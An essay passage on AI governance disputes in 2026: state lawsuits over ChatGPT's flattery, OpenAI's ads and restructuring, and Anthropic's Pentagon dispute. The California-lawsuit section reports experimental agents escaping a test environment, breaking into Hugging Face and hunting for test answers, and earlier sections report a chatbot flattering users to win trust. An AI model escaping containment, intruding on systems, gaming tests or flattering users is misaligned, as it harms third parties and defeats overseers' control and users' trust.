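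The coordinated group in San Francisco had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees it, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

### Florida and eight other states

State governments have also acted on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, asking a court to declare them a public nuisance, and OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and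 stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The restriction on new models goes far beyond what is needed to protect teenagers from a flattering chatbot.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own lawsuits. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Because these are consumer protection cases, the states may not have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of releasing agents that broke into other firms' computers. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*,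 2026).

The states treat flattery as evidence of manipulation. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. The experiments support part of this, since agreeable models did win more trust. But they don't show what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI's own account of April 2025 is that it misread its figures. That defence is weaker for later conduct, because after May 2025 OpenAI knew that its users' approval could badly mislead it.

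OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These include parental controls, reminders to take a break and, since August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter limits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that everything the states complain about may have happened before that version existed. It also reports that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults in the meantime.

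OpenAI wants any new rules to cover all AI companies, with good reason, since a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable on its own may lose users to one that doesn't. Large penalties could have a similar effect by warning other companies. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled comparable claims from nearly every state for $18 billion.

### Advertising as a second test

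ChatGPT carried no ads when GPT-4o began to flatter people. In May 2024 Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. A user could fairly have taken this as reassurance, though it was not quite a promise. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads, and on 9 February it began showing them in the United States to adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans still had no ads.

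OpenAI attached several promises:

- Ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users under 18 see no ads, and none appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics.
- OpenAI does not aim to increase the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

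OpenAI uses the subject of a ChatGPT conversation to choose which ads to show. People on the free version can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

The case for advertising is that it pays for free use. Every answer costs OpenAI money, and most of its users have no subscription. Without ads, the company would have to limit free use more tightly or give free users a worse model. Subscribers with good salaries would hardly notice, but a student who uses ChatGPT as a tutor and can't spare $20 a month for the next plan up would lose that help, and might gladly look at ads to keep it. Newspapers and search engines have long relied on advertising revenue.

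Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, announced on 4 February that Claude would stay free of ads, and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic added that even ads that never affected an answer would reward a company for keeping people talking, though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

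Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised not to run ads of the kind they showed. He also said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay. Anthropic has a free version, but it earns most of its money from businesses, so it needs advertisers less. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, said in January that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot, but Google too has less need of them, because it can pay for Gemini with the ads it sells beside search results.

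Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, made a more careful criticism in the *New York Times*. She accepted that the first ads would probably follow the company's rules, but expected pressure on those rules later, once a large part of its revenue depended on ads. She also suggested other ways to keep access cheap, such as charging businesses extra to subsidise everyone else. This answers much of Altman's argument in principle, although businesses could move to a cheaper supplier.

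A company that doesn't sell ads still has a reason to please its users. OpenAI relied largely on subscriptions when it released the April 2025 update, and a subscriber who feels flattered is more likely to renew. Claude was among the models that Cheng and colleagues tested for sycophancy. Anthropic has also said that it would explain its reasons if it ever changed its mind about ads, so its current policy is not a guarantee. Still, advertising strengthens the incentive to please, because each extra hour of conversation can bring in money, while a subscriber pays the same fee however long they chat.

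Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises. A tester could ask the same questions with ads on and off to see whether ads make the answers favour advertisers. The promise about time spent is harder to verify, because only OpenAI knows how much weight its training gives to answers that keep people talking, though it could let independent auditors check this.

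## OpenAI: investors and a charitable mission in one company

OpenAI promises that ads will never influence ChatGPT's answers, and someone must be able to enforce that promise when breaking it would be profitable. In most companies, only shareholders could hold managers to it. OpenAI's managers also answer to a charity, whose directors may put the public ahead of investors. OpenAI has reorganised twice to accommodate investors within this structure.

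### From nonprofit to capped profit

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to its purpose. Musk left the board in 2018. That year OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, its principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI said its first duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead.

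Donations could not pay for work on this scale. In 2019 the board moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, which raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, as high as 100 times, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that at 100 times, Microsoft's eventual $13 billion could earn $1.3 trillion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

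OpenAI warned investors in writing that they might lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and, according to Fried and Reiter, seem to have had a duty only to the mission. Fried and Reiter call people in this position mission guardians because they have the power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes.

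### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to press reports, some of them also thought he was selling products too fast to keep them safe. Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft had a 49% stake in the subsidiary but learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

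Nobody could outvote the directors, so Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One director replied, probably correctly under the 2019 terms, that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

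The directors held out for two more days and appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen three days earlier to replace him. On 22 November the board gave in. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

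The directors had complete legal control of a company that could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to them. Most employees also had shares to lose. Investors were backing out of plans to buy staff shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero.

The reasons so many people signed are less clear. Some surely thought of their shares, but others may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had told them so little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that profit drove the staff and Microsoft, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If the board had set out its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, but it would still have needed Microsoft's servers.

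### The terms of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) without a profit cap. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on ending the cap.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's recapitalization, because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with much of its work and property in California, and both states supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) told California's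 attorney general, Rob Bonta, that this would guarantee charitable funding in proportion to the company's revenue and profits. On 28 October both states announced that they would not object.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table shows who owned the company at that point.

| Holder | Stake | Power over the company's directors |
|---|---|---|
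| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set level | Appoints all of them and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | Can vote with other holders to remove a few |
| Other investors, current and former staff | 47% | Can vote with other holders to remove a few |

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and does not depend on the size of its stake. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months, and only with two-thirds of their votes. Together they own 74% of the company, so if votes are proportional to stakes, they need the holders of 49.3% to agree. Investors and staff other than Microsoft own only 47%, so they can't remove a director without Microsoft's support. If a director is removed, the Foundation chooses the replacement, who could hold the same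 views.

The rest of the bargain appears in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in Delaware's similar conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or anything else.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board must approve the company's actions in that area. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
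- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. The first chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to be off the company's board as well.
- The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares that vote on directors.
- Senior managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

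Some of these terms are weaker than they look. The Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must tell California 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission, but it does not need the state's consent. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in putting the mission first, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

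California also had its own interests. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed three gains: protection for charitable assets, priority for safety, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The third benefits California in particular, through jobs and tax revenue. An attorney general who wants a company to stay may hesitate to press it hard, though Bonta later showed that he was willing to sue.

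### What counts as safety

The rule on safety and security is the most unusual part of the new structure. On other matters, directors balance stockholders' returns against other interests, as at any PBC, but on safety and security they must disregard those returns. Under the certificate of incorporation, directors cannot be held liable for following this rule.

The label on a decision can therefore change the result. In the earlier hypothetical release decision, equal weights favoured releasing the model now, by 11 to 9. If the board treats the timing as a safety question and leaves out the investors' gains (10 from releasing now, 4 from waiting), waiting wins by 5 to 1, even though the harm to outsiders is the same in both calculations.

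Neither attorney general clearly defined which matters count as safety issues. Their definition covers everything the safety committee does, so the committee can bring a matter under the rule by taking it up. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety questions, which would leave directors free, or even obliged, to ignore profit much of the time. But directors who prefer to weigh profit as well can describe the same projects as ordinary product decisions.

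The flattering update of April 2025 shows how easily that could happen, since flattery then seemed to be a matter of the model's personality rather than safety. Under the later rule, a board that saw it the same way could have weighed users' approval and the company's growth against the risk. It is also unclear whether the rule covers how much computing power safety researchers get, or how long ChatGPT encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking. The rule probably does cover the teenager, since California required OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

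Ignoring investors also doesn't require the board to be cautious. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everybody, and a director who expects it to cure diseases may think that every month of delay leads to more deaths. Another might argue that OpenAI must lead the field to have any influence on safety, and needs investors' money to do so. That director would then consider profit as a means to the mission. The rule forbids directors to hold back a safety measure because it would lower the share price, but they can often make the same decision for a permitted reason.

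### Guardians who do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in 2025 before the two states approved OpenAI's new structure, warns that mission guardians will give way to "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who hold shares. The warning applies to the new structure too, because the 2025 terms limit what shareholders can do with their votes, and Altman's return did not depend on votes.

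The chapter considers how a company might pay such people without giving them a reason to oppose the guardians. It could grant staff more shares if it met safety targets over three years and fewer if it had accidents. This might work for harms that show up quickly, but a researcher whose shares have already vested won't lose anything when a danger appears ten years later. A company could also borrow from investors who agree to forgo repayment if it achieves its social aims, and then pay its staff in cash. Few investors would lend on those terms, and OpenAI needs far more money than they could supply.

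Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In a letter to both attorneys general, Public Citizen called the nonprofit a rubber stamp and wanted it dissolved, with its wealth passed to other charitable uses. The nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is an obvious counterexample, although he was soon reinstated. Since then, a safety committee might have changed many decisions in private, but the public can hardly be expected to trust a safeguard without seeing evidence that it works.

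### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little. They add that people who answer to nobody may also do too much, both hurting investors and defeating their own purpose. They call this "double trouble" and say it has happened twice, at OpenAI in 2023 and at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave some control with an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades, Unilever and the board kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on.

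In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory by letting the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements and continue selling in Israel. The Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a line to the announcement promising to stay in Israel, and the Ben & Jerry's board publicly disowned it.

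At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund sold shares worth $111 million. Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories, so the directors' attempt to end sales in the settlements had helped to continue them indefinitely.

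The independent directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. The new owner set a term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, and they are contesting the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and the people they had considered most careful about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competing firms, while Altman stayed. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, though nobody can know what it would have done under a different chief executive.

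Two failures are not much evidence. Even if only one in three such arrangements broke down like this, two picked at random would both break down one time in nine. These two cases are also not a random sample, because a boardroom quarrel is more likely to make the news than twenty quiet years. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

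The damage to Unilever is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter write that its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but they note that it also published disappointing results in those days. According to the headline of the news report they cite, the fall was due to rising commodity prices. The sales by state pension funds are better evidence of damage, because several of those states had laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel.

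The trouble at both companies may have come as much from boards having too little power as from their having too much. Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's board because it controlled the assets and could hand them to Zinger. OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could quit. Both boards tried something drastic without the practical power to carry it through.

Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they compare OpenAI with companies whose guardians want the same thing as investors. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose the directors, but they need Hershey to make money because the trust's share of the profits supports a school. OpenAI's Foundation also gets richer as the company does, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable project. Hershey's record shows that control by a charity can work, but not that it works when mission and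 profit conflict.

Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's guardians will soon repeat the 2023 firing of Sam Altman. The directors are new, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. The safety committee also has milder powers than the old board tried to use. Delaying one model for a month would annoy investors, but it would be unlikely to make 700 employees threaten to resign, as they did in 2023. A committee that used such powers occasionally would answer both criticisms better than one that saved them for an emergency.

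### What the charity gave up

Former OpenAI employees, lawyers and academics made a different objection in two open letters titled *Not For Private Gain*, published in April and May 2025. They argued that OpenAI's promises to the public had been legally binding because the mission came before profit in everything the organisation did. In the first letter, they opposed the plan to end the nonprofit's control. In the second, they objected that the revised plan would let directors balance the mission against profit, even though the nonprofit would keep the right to choose those directors.

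The attorneys general addressed part of this objection with the rule on safety. But making AGI benefit everyone also depends on who can afford the technology and who receives the wealth it creates, and on these questions OpenAI's directors may now consider investors' returns.

The letters also objected to ending the profit cap, which could leave the public with less money if AGI proves very profitable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the caps would have limited all investors together to $2 trillion. If AGI eventually produced $10 trillion of profit, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the old terms, but a 26% stake would bring it only $2.6 trillion. If profits came to $1 trillion, the nonprofit might have received nothing under the old terms, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion.

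So the new terms are better for the charity unless OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale, which is the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI can reply that investors would not have invested enough with the cap in place, and that a share of a company that runs out of money is worth nothing. This is a fair point about raising capital, but it doesn't follow that 26% was the right stake for the charity.

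Critics also complain that the same people sit on both boards. At first, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. The safety committee is part of the Foundation's board, so all its members other than Kolter had to be directors of both. The Foundation had to add a second director who wasn't on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* counts two such directors out of eleven and says that this satisfies the agreement's wording but not its intent.

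OpenAI defends the overlap between its nonprofit and company boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Its history gives that some support, because the 2023 board seems to have badly misjudged its staff and its largest investor. Directors who know the business are less likely to make that mistake, but they are also more likely to have already approved a product for the company before they judge it against the mission.

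### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, dropped the case and sued again that August. He claimed that OpenAI had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning the nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

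The result leaves the attorneys general with even more responsibility. Delaware does not let donors or the public sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission can write to an attorney general, but may not get a reply.

The verdict also removed an obstacle to OpenAI's planned stock market listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California groups, asked Bonta to reexamine the agreement before the listing. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets from conflicts of interest. It also asked him to investigate possible conflicts behind OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras.

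A valuation before the listing would be useful, because selling shares to the public would make the 2025 bargain harder to undo. If California later decided that the Foundation deserved 35%, the extra shares would have to come partly from ordinary investors who had bought theirs in good faith. A listing would also make it easier for small stockholders to sue directors for balancing interests badly, but they could not win a case merely because the directors had put the mission first on a question of safety.

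### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when about 700 AI agents built on them got out of the test environment and broke into the platform. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

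California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI had removed the protections it puts on released models and, he says, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. He also accuses the company of misleading the public. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to his investigators but had disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

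OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That may be true, but OpenAI, unlike the other laboratories, has promised California that its mission alone will decide questions of safety.

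The incident exposes a gap in the 2025 terms. The safety committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but these models had not been released. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have demanded a safer test environment. But it can act only on what it knows, and OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told the company days later.

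California also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. The 2025 agreement gave Bonta's office regular meetings with the company's managers, but he says in his complaint that OpenAI answered a subpoena with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings had not made OpenAI forthcoming with the state when something went wrong.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have used against a company that had made no agreement with the state. He wants a court order to end the practices, the return of any profits from them, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every Californian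 who relied on a misleading statement, the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Some of that money would come from the Foundation, whose charitable assets Bonta is also responsible for protecting.

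## Anthropic and the Pentagon: refusing a large customer

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a state claims to be protecting the public from an AI company. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the company said it was protecting the public from two things the department, its customer, might do.

### The contract and its two exceptions

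American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

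Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or enforce either ban by technical means, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

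In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### The ultimatum

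When Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

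Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

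The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the department wanted

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people would determine what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued more carefully, in a brief for the government, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Milton Friedman made a similar complaint about executives who take over the work of government without being elected. Voters can't dismiss Amodei as they could a president who misused AI.

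The department also denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported.

Officials also worried that a model might refuse or fail in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also pointed to an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working.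 Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

### What Anthropic refused, and why

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. That objection could disappear as models improve.

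Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly on moral grounds, telling Hegseth in its reply that it violated Americans' fundamental rights. Amodei had also told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency that promised to obey the law could still, for example, buy location records from data brokers and use a model to work out where millions of people worship and whom they meet.

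Anthropic accepted that the military, not its suppliers, should make operational decisions. It described its exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use, and offered to help the department switch suppliers if the department could not accept them.

If the department wanted neither use, as Parnell said, the two limits would have restricted it little. But later officials might want something else, and a spokesman's statement would not bind them as a contract would. The main difficulty was with borderline cases. Under the department's clause, its lawyers would decide what was lawful, while under Anthropic's terms the company could say that a lawful use broke the contract. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the department had good reason to object, because commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack. Clearer definitions might have solved that problem,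 and the two sides were still exchanging drafts when the designation arrived.

Lin held that the department could choose any supplier it liked, and AFPI accepts that a supplier may turn the government down. So either side could have ended the contract. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports.

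In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. The final rulings also differed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
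|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. This is a reasonable point about a long-term supplier, though Lin noted that the department tests every new version before using it.

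At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a reason to be careful with any company's model. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than rival models, so it had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic.

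The two courts disagree most directly about why the government acted. The Washington majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal of the contract term is enough to explain why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why the agency that regulates housing finance also had to stop, or why a military contractor could not use Claude for its own payroll.

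Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling left the designation under the 2018 law in place. In early September, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive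 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Whom does the department represent?

The department's position is roughly that an elected government acts for the public, so a supplier that helps the government should help the public too. This argument is strong where the public can see what the government does and vote on it.

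But voters can't judge a surveillance programme they don't know about, and a majority may be content to let the government watch a minority. Soldiers also have a stake, because they would use the model. A limit that makes Claude less useful in battle could get them killed, but so could an unreliable weapon. Foreign civilians can't vote in American elections and have very little chance of suing.

Anthropic's limits protected these groups unevenly. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, who can at least turn to courts and elections. The ban on autonomous weapons could protect foreigners, but only from attacks in which no human made the decision. Both bans were floors, or minimum protections, which Anthropic set where it thought the law or the technology was inadequate. It did not try to give every affected person's claims fair weight.

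A company that sets minimum standards for how a government uses its product needs some authority. Anthropic's comes from its right not to sell. This authority is weaker than the authority an election gives, but it is also less dangerous, because a government that disagrees can buy from someone else. Salesforce took the opposite view of its immigration contracts and let the customer decide how to use its products within the law.

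### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion in February 2026. The designation put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. Hegseth had described most of these measures at the meeting, so Amodei knew when he refused that it could cost the company a great deal.

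Other people paid part of it:

- More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic in fear or confusion. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.
- Investors raised similar concerns with the company, though several investment firms and foundations later filed a brief supporting it.
- Military contractors had to find out where they had used Claude and, in some cases, rebuild their products. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.
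- Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power. Hegseth's original order would have forced them to choose between the two.

The order against contractors was the most dangerous one, because Anthropic cannot run Claude without other companies' data centres. Amodei (2026) replied on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the law applied only to the use of Claude in work for the department. Lin agreed that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott.

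The department also lost a model its officials had praised. In early March its chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, so they had to replace the model while the country was at war.

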